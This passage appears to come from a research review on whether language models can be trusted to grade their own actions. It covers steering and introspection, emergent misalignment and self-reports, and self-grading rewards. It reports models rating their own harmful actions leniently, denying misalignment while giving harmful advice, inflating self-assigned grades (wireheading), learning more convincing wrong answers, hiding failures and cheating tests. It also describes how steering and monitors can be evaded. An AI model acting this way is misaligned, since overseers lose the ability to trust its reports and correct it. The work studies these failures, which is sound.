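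Many developers have a practical reason to ask the model for a verdict in a follow-up question. The software can reuse the computation from processing the conversation, so this takes less computation than having a grader read everything again. Khullar and colleagues think it probably also makes the verdict somewhat less accurate.

The advantage of a fresh context may be smaller for ordinary reviewing. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors inserted into 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts. He scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real. Reviews in a fresh context scored 28.6% and single reviews with the full history scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the same session scored 21.7%, clearly worse than a fresh one.

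That experiment deserves little weight. Song excluded one of the three same-session runs because he couldn't verify its records, and the result depends on that exclusion. The errors also came from Song rather than the model, so by Khullar and colleagues' reasoning the test would tend to miss the bias. But the experiment does show that a fresh context doesn't make a weak reviewer strong, since even the best arrangement found only about 28% of the inserted errors.

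The leniency can also look like collusion. Safety researchers worry that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, might protect copies of itself by rating their harmful actions as safe. Khullar and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that were very unlikely to be scheming. A low risk score for the model's own leak is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and the scores would still be unreliable if bad intent were ruled out.

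Khullar and colleagues ran short, simple experiments. They did not study agents that work for hundreds of turns, or what happens after software compresses the context and removes the turn in which the agent acted. They had few cases in which a model took a severely harmful action unprompted, and only the code-correctness set had test results to check the ratings against. The same-turn condition was also slightly artificial because the actions came from runs that didn't include a rating request, which may have made the bias look smaller than it is.

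## Steered activations: whether the model notices

A fresh context removes planted text and the model's own earlier turns, but it doesn't remove activation steering if the operator also steers the fresh copy. Steering itself adds no text to the context, so a model could notice it only from odd text it has produced or by somehow detecting the change in its own activations. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

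### How steering stays active

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, which pass their results along in a running vector called the residual stream. Steering changes that vector partway up the stack:

1. The operator runs the model on two sets of text, such as one about cooking and one about other subjects, and records the activations at a chosen layer.
2. The operator subtracts the average of the second set from the average of the first. The difference is the steering direction.
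3. As the model computes each token, software adds the direction at that layer, scaled to a chosen strength, and the remaining layers work from the changed values.

The steering is therefore still on when the supplier-email agent judges its own email, as the circularity objection's second premise assumes, but it might barely change the verdict even if it changed the email. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that an operator can reuse one vector across contexts, but that its effect on the output depends on the activations in each context and on what the later layers compute.

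### Restarts in steered answers

McKenzie and colleagues asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions or organise a closet, while steering them towards unrelated topics. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. They tuned the steering strength for each feature so that a model's first attempt at an answer averaged 30 out of 100. Without steering, the models averaged about 90. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers and marked where a model had openly started again.

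In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain probability while steering pushed it towards human body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, although the second still mentioned Snell's law, which is about optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved its answer in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts worked. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, stayed below 1%. McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether size, architecture or training caused the difference. They also counted only explicit restarts, so they missed cases where a model returned to the question without comment.

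None of the models restarted in 7,892 unsteered answers. On questions like these, a restart is strong evidence that something is wrong with the model, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since more than nine in ten steered answers had none. Restarts also depended on steering strength, because weak steering gave the model little to correct and strong steering made it repeat itself.

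Llama-3.3-70B did considerably better when McKenzie and colleagues prompted it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. It restarted in 31.7% of answers and improved in 14.8%. Slightly under half of the restarts worked, about the same as without the prompt, so the prompt increased the number of attempts but not their success rate. The researchers caution that it may simply make the model more likely to write restart phrases. Their control without steering also left out the prompt, so the results don't show how often it would cause needless restarts in an unsteered model.

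A developer can use this prompt without knowing that anything has happened to the model, unlike Enkhbayar's warning about compromised training. Other versions told the model that someone was steering it and named the topic, but the general instruction to monitor itself worked best.

A system prompt may also make a steered model's reasoning more open, though the evidence is slight. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, steered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 towards rationalising its decisions in a coding task. When an irrelevant remark changed the model's choice, its reasoning disclosed the remark's influence 63% of the time under steering alone, and 92% to 100% of the time when one of three system prompts was added. Each percentage comes from about 20 changed choices, and on a second task steering hadn't reduced disclosure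 to begin with. A separate model judged the disclosure, so the result concerns what an outside reader can find rather than self-grading.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern as the drift prompt. McKenzie and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on written examples of answers containing an off-topic passage, an acknowledgement of the mistake and a new start. To avoid teaching the model to go off topic, they trained it only on the correction and what came after. The steered model restarted more often when the training data contained more of these examples, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. They tested only one training recipe on one small model and did not steer the model during training. Doing so might have taught it to correct itself while steered.

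### The same off-topic text without the steering

The experiment most directly relevant to circularity separates the off-topic text from the steering that produced it. McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered, off-topic answers, placed them in the assistant turn of an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B, and let the model continue freely. They compared the results with the same model's answers to the same questions when it was steered throughout.

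| Condition | Answers | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, given the first 500 characters | 200 | 7.0% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, given the first 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, given the first 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, given the first 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% | About 95% |
| Steered throughout | Not given | 2–3% | About 50% |

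The steered rate is lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment because this test used questions that had produced long off-topic answers, so it excluded questions where the model had caught itself early.

Steering made restarts rarer and less likely to succeed. Multiplying the two rates gives a recovery rate of roughly 10% of answers for the unsteered model and 1% to 1.5% for the steered model. The weights were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that an influence on the activations can impair the process that is supposed to correct for it, as the objection claims. But the steered model did sometimes recover, and the damage lasts only as long as the steering, since the same weights did far better without it.

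Restarting doesn't require insight into activations, since the off-topic text alone made the unsteered model stop.

Even so, the model continued the off-topic text in nearly nine cases out of ten. The text was in the model's own turn, where the models Tsui tested overlooked simple errors, and nobody had asked it to judge anything. It might do much better in both conditions if asked directly for a verdict. McKenzie and colleagues measured spontaneous restarts, so their figures don't measure how often a model catches problems when asked to review its own output.

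Something further seems to happen after a successful restart, because the model tends to stay on topic although the steering continues. One explanation is that it has just written some relevant text and keeps going in the same vein. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues scored three kinds of steered text for relevance, using 447 recoveries:

- With nothing before it, steered text scored 8.7.
- After a relevant passage that the unsteered model had written, it scored 30.4.
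- After the steered model's own correction, it scored 54.5.

Relevant text therefore accounts for about half of the gain. The rest may arise because the act of correcting engages other parts of the network, or because the words of a correction are unusually good at keeping an answer on track. Part of it could also be a selection effect, since the 447 cases were by definition ones in which the correction had worked.

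McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features inside the model whose activity differed between relevant and irrelevant answers. Switching them off cut the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off 26 comparable features chosen at random didn't reduce it. This is some evidence that the features contribute to restarts, but most restarts still occurred without them, so they are at best part of the mechanism.

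### Irrelevant steering and harmful steering

All of this steering pushed the model towards irrelevant topics rather than harm. Any reader can tell that an answer about body positions doesn't fit a question about probability. But an agreeable agent that writes "the attachment is fine to send" has given a fluent, relevant answer.

McKenzie and colleagues deliberately made their test easier by keeping concrete features, such as descriptions of Hawaiian holidays, and dropping abstract ones, such as a tendency to turn down requests diplomatically. They did this because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. The steering a firm would worry about, such as towards agreeableness, distrust or indifference to rules, is abstract, so the 3.8% figure is probably too optimistic for it. McKenzie and colleagues list harmful steering as the most important open question for alignment.

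Resistance to steering isn't always desirable. Zheng and colleagues used steering to make Qwen3 safer, and a model that resisted all steering would also resist these safety improvements.

### Detecting a concept in the activations

If a model could detect steering before it wrote anything, it wouldn't need to spot an odd answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by telling Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asking whether they detected one. The injected concepts were 50 ordinary words, and the steering continued while the model answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before the word appeared in its answer and then named the right concept. This order was required because a model could otherwise detect the concept by reading its own output.

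Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the model contradicted itself by denying that it detected anything and adding that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

The model also had to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

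Another of Lindsey's experiments is less reassuring, because it shows that steering can change a model's account of what it meant to do. He forced Opus 4.1 to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread after the answer, didn't have the same effect. An agent steered towards sending the bank file might describe the email as its own plan, though nobody has tested that.

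Open models can also detect injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, which detected a modest share of them with no false alarms. The ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Before that training, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

Training to refuse seems to hide some of the ability, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts at all. Removing the activation direction responsible for refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Here is what those rates would mean if someone had steered half of all conversations:

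| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Chance of steering after "no" | Chance of steering after "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 47% | Close to 100% |
| Refusal direction removed | 28% | 90% |

If the released model denies being steered, that is almost no evidence that it wasn't. The altered version's denials are more useful, but if only one conversation in 1,000 involved steering, fewer than 1% of its reports of steering would be correct. A firm also wouldn't want an agent that can't refuse, so it would have to use the altered version only for detection.

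A yes can also be misleading because steering might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections into the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also increased "yes" answers to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey ran the same kind of control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase. The problem may be confined to small models, but anyone using this check should include some questions whose answer is plainly no.

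Recent results still vary a lot between models. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and one of them gave only 3 false reports in 972 clean trials. But a steered model may output the injected word without detecting anything. Among the models that followed an instruction to give the first word that came to mind, only Gemma 3 27B named the injected concept less often than when asked about its thoughts. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that models are generally much better at detecting that something happened than at identifying what it was. Detection alone would be enough for a safety check, which can stop an action without identifying the topic of the steering.

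Some experiments turn the steering off before the model answers. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the model wrote every token with the steering off, so it was reporting on an earlier injection while its current computation was intact. For a firm whose attacker controls the machine, the relevant tests keep steering the model throughout its answer.

### Whether noticing leads to resisting

Models detect steering much more often after training. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on 500 injected concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. Detection rates rose from between 0% and about 8% before training to between 43% and 95.5% afterwards, with no false alarms on clean inputs.

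The models learned something narrower than those figures suggest. Fonseca Rivera and Africa deliberately taught them to ignore random vectors of the same size, and Gemma 2 9B did so 94% of the time. They count this as a success, but a meaningless vector can still disrupt an agent. The same model also detected only 1% to 9% of meaningful vectors that pointed in directions unlike those in its training, and an attacker could exploit that gap. The training also reduced the model's score on school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. With a slightly weaker version of the same training, detection stayed high and the score was 33.2%.

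Fonseca Rivera and Africa then tested whether these models were harder to steer. They steered five of them towards a particular wrong answer on 150 factual questions, at six strengths, and measured how often the models gave that answer.

| Model | Detection before and after training | Steered-for wrong answers before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% → 90.8% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
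| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% → 50.0% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% → 43.3% | 33.0% → 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% → 85.5% | 24.2% → 28.6% |

Every model became easier to steer after training, partly because strong steering had often made the untrained models incoherent, and incoherent responses don't count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly. For a firm, fluent wrong answers are arguably worse than incoherent ones, because nobody reading them would suspect anything.

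The one test with harmful steering, which used a direction that promotes compliance, had a similar result. The trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with harmful requests 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the untrained version at every steering strength. But even without steering, training had raised its compliance with these requests from 1% to 23%, so much of the difference comes from fine-tuning having weakened its refusals.

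Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that a model detects steering and produces its answer along separate paths. In Gemma 2 9B, the later layers gradually turned different injected concepts towards one shared direction, which the model could then report in words. This process did not remove the injected concept from the computation that produced the answer. A model could therefore report that it was being steered and still give the steered answer.

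The experiments don't quite settle whether noticing the steering ever helps, because they compare models before and after training that changed much besides detection. A cleaner test would compare the trials in which a single model detected the steering with those in which it didn't, or have the model report any steering first and then act on that report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa think resistance probably needs its own training, in which a model learns to answer correctly despite the steering. They don't know whether a model trained that way would still report the steering.

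## Misaligned fine-tuning: whether the model reports itself

An operator can switch off activation steering, but altered weights are in every copy of the model, which makes them the hardest case for self-grading. Most research on this case uses emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no explanation. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. For example, it told a user fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to those questions, while a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did about half the time.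 The fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a routine safety test could miss the change.

Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect. In the original tests, fine-tuning on the same insecure code didn't either if the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore think the intent suggested by the examples matters as well as their content. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this by treating the assistant as a character. A model learns to simulate many characters in early training, and later training selects and refines one of them. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious in other ways too, so training on such code makes the assistant more like a malicious character.

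Nobody trained these models to hide what they had become, so a firm with a damaged agent might learn something by asking it.

### Self-ratings before and after realignment

Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to realign each model by fine-tuning it again on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured the harmfulness of the model's answers to 320 provocative prompts, counting only the worst of ten answers to each. They also asked the model to rate itself, without showing it any examples of its behaviour. In an indirect version of the question, the model had to answer something unrelated in one language if it was harmless and in another if it was harmful.

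The table shows averages over the three sizes, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Model | Harmfulness of its answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | Near 0 |
| Fine-tuned on wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then realigned | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then realigned | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings rose when the models became more harmful and fell after realignment. Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that an earlier version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code also rated itself low, scoring the security of its code at 15 and its own alignment at 40, both out of 100.

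The realigned trivia models are more worrying because their self-ratings fell by about three quarters, while the harmfulness of their answers fell by only about two fifths. The two smaller models account for most of this gap, since the full-size GPT-4.1 did recover, from 0.80 to 0.18. A firm that retrained a damaged small model and then asked it whether it was harmless would have got an overly reassuring answer.

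Retraining can also leave misalignment that ordinary questions don't reveal. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The resulting models could pass the standard tests but still give misaligned answers when a prompt shared features with the insecure code data. A realigned model's improved self-ratings may likewise hold only for ordinary conversation.

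### Coherent and inverted personas

In April 2026, a second study found models that gave harmful answers but said they were aligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on each of six narrow datasets. They asked each resulting model 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice. Another model scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as harmful.

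They also showed each model 150 pairs of descriptions, each pair describing a clearly aligned AI system and a clearly misaligned one, and asked which system it resembled more. One misaligned system, for example, described itself as considering gender equality unnecessary.

| Fine-tuned on | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
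| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Weckauff and colleagues say that the models in the top row have a coherent persona, because their self-description matches their behaviour. The other three have an inverted persona, and a firm that relied on this question would have cleared them all.

Scoring a model by the worst of ten runs makes it look more harmful than it typically is. If each answer has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 65% when p is 10%. The insecure-code model may therefore have answered harmlessly up to nine times out of ten, and if so, it did resemble the aligned system more. This explanation doesn't fit the security and legal models, which were at least as harmful on this measure as most of the models that chose the misaligned description.

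The inverted models rated themselves less favorably on a scale than in a forced choice. They rated their own misalignment between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. Vaugrante and colleagues' insecure-code models averaged a similar 0.36, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. A forced choice records only which description fits better, so it can miss a partial shift. A firm that had kept the original model's ratings for comparison would have noticed the rise.

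Weckauff and colleagues don't know what makes a dataset produce one persona or the other. The split may reflect how researchers wrote the examples, since the three coherent datasets all came from one earlier project and the three inverted ones came from two others. The difference between code and advice can't explain the split alone, because bad legal advice and bad medical advice produced different personas. Betley and colleagues describe the legal and security data as subtly harmful, and mention medical data of the same kind. Fine-tuning Qwen on that medical data would help separate the effect of subject from that of style.

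The split also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, though less sharply. Models trained on bad financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description 95%, 81% and 76% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security and legal data chose the aligned one 99%, 90% and 86% of the time.

### What am I like, did I write this, how harmful is this text?

When a model chooses between descriptions of itself, it is answering a question about what it is like. A firm might instead ask it whether it wrote a particular text, or how harmful the text is. A model can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, though people easily confuse them.

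Weckauff and colleagues tested whether models recognise their own writing by showing each one its real answer next to an alternative and asking which it would be more likely to produce. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was mild, but 14% of the time when it was harmful. The financial-advice model picked its own answer 99% of the time when it was harmful, but did no better than chance when it was mild.

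These results may be weak evidence about whether a model recognises its own answers, because each answer was paired with an alternative of the opposite level of harm. A model that always picked the harmless text would score 100% on its mild answers and 0% on its harmful ones without recognising any of them. The insecure-code model came close to that pattern, so its choices were probably another way of describing what it is like.

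News summaries make a cleaner test because neither text the model compares is harmful. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed models one summary they had written and one by Claude, and asked which was their own. Harmful fine-tuning reduced accuracy to about chance in all but one case. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code also scored about chance, although it still reliably identified itself as an OpenAI model when asked. A misaligned agent might therefore be unable to say whether it wrote a suspicious email, even if it was not trying to hide it.

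Judging how harmful a text is comes closest to what a grader does. Weckauff and colleagues asked each model to predict the harm score of its answer, either before writing the answer or while able to see it. Seeing the answer improved the predictions only modestly. Every model overrated the harm in its mild answers and underrated it in its harmful ones. The models made the same errors with other models' answers, so bias toward their own answers doesn't fully explain the errors.

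This looks like a damaged moral sense, but regression to the mean could produce it too. Suppose the judge's scores and a model's ratings both average 3, have the same spread, and have a correlation of 0.6. If the relationship is linear, the model's average rating for answers that the judge scored j is:

E(rating | j) = 3 + 0.6(j − 3)

The model gives an average rating of 4.2 to answers that the judge scored 5, and 1.8 to answers that the judge scored 1. It is no more lenient than the judge overall, although these averages can make it look as if it excuses harm and exaggerates minor problems. Extreme scores are partly due to errors by the judge that the model doesn't share, so the model's ratings of those answers tend to be closer to the middle. The limits of the scale add to this effect, because no answer can be rated below 1 or above 5.

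One way to check this would be to group the answers by the model's ratings instead. If regression to the mean is the whole explanation, the judge should then seem to overrate the answers the model rated as mild and underrate those it rated as harmful. Comparing the fine-tuned models' ratings with the original Qwen's ratings of the same answers would show whether fine-tuning made them worse graders.

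The rating errors didn't differ noticeably between the coherent and inverted models, so a model's description of itself was a poor guide to how it graded text. The financial-advice model was one of the models most likely to call themselves misaligned, yet it stood out as a bad grader of harmless text, typically giving a 3 to answers that the judge had scored 1.

### Self-knowledge or a villain's role

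A model can admit to being misaligned without self-knowledge. If fine-tuning has turned the assistant into a malicious character, it may answer "yes" when asked whether it is malicious because that is what the character would say. Weckauff and colleagues favour this explanation for the coherent models, though they don't rule out some access to internal states.

The inverted models fit the idea less well, since a character that had become generally malicious should also describe itself as malicious. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting the traits behind self-description. In the models' activations, the direction separating harmful from harmless answers was nearly at right angles to the one separating bad self-ratings from good ones. This is consistent with two separate mechanisms, but it was equally true of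 the coherent models, so it doesn't explain why only some models describe themselves wrongly.

When an inverted model describes itself, it may just be repeating what AI assistants usually say about themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 ordinary models to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The models also predicted a rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Fine-tuning on insecure code might change a model's behaviour while leaving this standard self-description mostly intact.

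Weckauff and colleagues also found that a model's self-ratings can change without a matching change in how harmful its answers are. They fine-tuned Qwen on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, and then on the bad advice. The resulting models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but their answers were about equally harmful.

The best evidence for real self-knowledge comes from traits that a model couldn't report just by playing a stock character, such as a villain. Lindsey describes work in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The model could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of its choices. In another experiment, researchers used only a steering vector to make a model seek risks, and the model could still describe itself as risk-seeking.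 These experiments dealt with preferences in decisions, though, and a model that can report how it weighs options may not be able to report that it has become harmful.

The phrase "playing a role" may also understate how much a misaligned model has changed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin raised the scores of those figures' mistaken beliefs by only 0.05. Emergent misalignment raised the scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the misaligned model also stood by false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the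 models that played historical figures. The misaligned model therefore seems to have changed more than its manner of speaking, although the two kinds of model were tested on different statements, none of them about the model itself.

Most of the misaligned models that Tagade and colleagues tested gave many different answers when asked repeatedly who they were. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire on moral values while playing 100 different people. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. Fine-tuning on secure code also raised the share, to 48%. The insecure-code models were also less consistent when they answered the same item again in the same role. A misaligned model that rates itself 10 out of 10 for evil may therefore just have a tendency to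 choose extreme ratings, so a firm should ask many times and in several formats.

Even an admission made in character can warn the firm, but a denial is weak evidence that a model is aligned. Three of the six harmful models that Weckauff and colleagues tested chose the aligned description every time. A model playing a malicious character could also lie about being harmful if the character had something to gain, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues' models had no reason to hide it. *Introspection Adapters* describes this kind of untrained self-awareness as unreliable, and some researchers have tried to improve it by training models to report on themselves.

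## Training and rewarding models for reports on themselves

Training a model to report on itself means rewarding some reports over others, and the model may learn to give whatever report the reward favours, true or not. This source of bias is separate from self-attribution, since the graders that Khullar and colleagues tested were lenient even though they were not rewarded for their verdicts.

Rewards could shape the supplier-email agent's verdicts only during reinforcement learning, when the training software scored the model's outputs and adjusted its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The weights no longer change while the agent works. If lenient self-grades scored well during training, the deployed agent will tend to grade leniently, and so will a fresh copy of it.

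### When a good grade pays

In the simplest case, a model's reward is the grade it gives itself. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied whether such a model learns to do its task or just to give itself high grades. Manipulating the measure of success like this is called wireheading, after experiments in which rats kept stimulating their brains' pleasure centres through electrodes instead of seeking food.

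Africa and Ting first prove when wireheading pays. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, some manipulating action is always available and always earns 1, and honest work earns at most r per step on average, where r is below 1. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes a reward n steps away worth γⁿ times as much as one now. A model that always manipulates collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

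A model that works honestly for one step, and then does whatever brings the most reward, collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Subtracting this from the first total, 1/(1 − γ), leaves 1 − r, which is always above zero. If honest work received an average reward of 0.2, each honest step would reduce the model's total reward by at least 0.8, however heavily later rewards were weighted.

The proof describes the policy that earns the most reward, but training may not find that policy. The proof also doesn't show that the model must neglect its task. A model that writes an answer and then gives itself a 1 gets the full reward whether the answer is good or bad, so the reward gives it no incentive to improve or spoil the answer.

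For the experiment, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. They used three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

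The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompt to ask for a grade. If the request alone made models overrate themselves, they would do so equally in both. Any extra inflation under Selfgrade must come from the model's control over its reward.

The summaries showed a lot of extra inflation, with the average grade exceeding the average outside score by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 under Selfgrade, while its outside score was about 0.05, compared with an outside score of 0.20 in the control condition. Inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20 under Selfgrade, and Honest produced almost none on reviews or arithmetic. Mistral inflated its grades while still getting 75% of its arithmetic right.

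The 0.55 shouldn't all count as overconfidence, because the outside score for summaries measures how many words they share with a reference summary, and a good summary can share few. This problem affects both conditions, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. Both models were small and the tasks were easy. A larger model might inflate its grades less, or less obviously.

Developers seldom let a model set its own reward directly. More often, they have the model judge several of its answers and then train it to prefer the ones it accepted. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, did this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on school mathematics, without showing the judge an answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%.

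Part of the explanation is that training had taught the model to give more convincing wrong answers. Zhou gave the trained model's wrong answers to the judge as it was before training. On a subset of the questions, the judge accepted 89% of them, compared with 65% of the wrong answers from before training. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not outpace accuracy.

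The damage depends on how often the model is wrong, since the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model was allowed to reason, the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy was about 9 to 13 percentage points instead of 74. Having the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's answer cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. A judge can do this for a sum, but it can't always work out independently what an email should contain.

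The problem can go unnoticed in a short training run. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations got much better at reasoning before its accuracy suddenly collapsed, and its reward kept rising throughout. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. So self-grading may sometimes need only a little outside information, at least where somebody knows the correct answers.

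### When honesty earns nothing

Much reinforcement learning rewards only the result, such as a program that passes its tests, and ignores what the model tells the user when it fails. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested how such training affects honesty. Their main task was to combine four numbers into a target number. They started with a small Qwen model that already admitted about 68% of its failures, and ran the same training procedure on it 20 times.

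The 20 resulting models were similarly good at the task, solving between 34% and 49% of the problems. But the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%, with half the models above the starting rate and half below. In another test, Feng and colleagues saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the random sampling. The final rates of admitting failure ranged from 11% to 88%, the widest spread in eight such tests.

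The reward scored only the solution, but training still discouraged the model from admitting failure. When some attempts at a problem succeeded and others failed, training made everything in the failed answers less likely, including any admission of failure. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, Feng and colleagues shielded the admissions from this penalty, and the admission rate rose by 19 percentage points on average. Admission rates still varied between runs even with the penalty removed entirely, so the penalty can't fully explain the variation. Use of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", varied just as much between runs when the training examples gave no rule for when to use it, and became almost perfectly consistent once they did. The admission rate seems to have drifted partly because nothing in the training specified when the model should admit failure. A firm that moves its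 agent to a retrained model with the same test scores therefore can't assume that the new model will admit mistakes as often as the old one did.

Rewarding admissions directly can bring them back, but only if the model still makes some, because reinforcement strengthens outputs the model produces. Feng and colleagues also tried penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed answers. This roughly halved the spread between runs but somewhat reduced the small model's accuracy. The instability isn't universal, since they found no comparably large spread in smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models.

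### When admitting fault pays

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists what the answer should have achieved, states whether it did so, and mentions any uncertainties or judgement calls. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on the answer and reports this in its confession is rewarded for both.

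The confession judge can be fooled. If it couldn't, it could grade the main answer directly and confessions would be unnecessary. Barak and colleagues argue that a model will usually confess honestly because honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward. For example, on a hard programming task, an honest attempt might have a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them. The trick earns more reward on average, so training favours it. A false denial might also fool the confession judge half the time. But the model knows what it did and can support a true admission by pointing to the offending line. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it.

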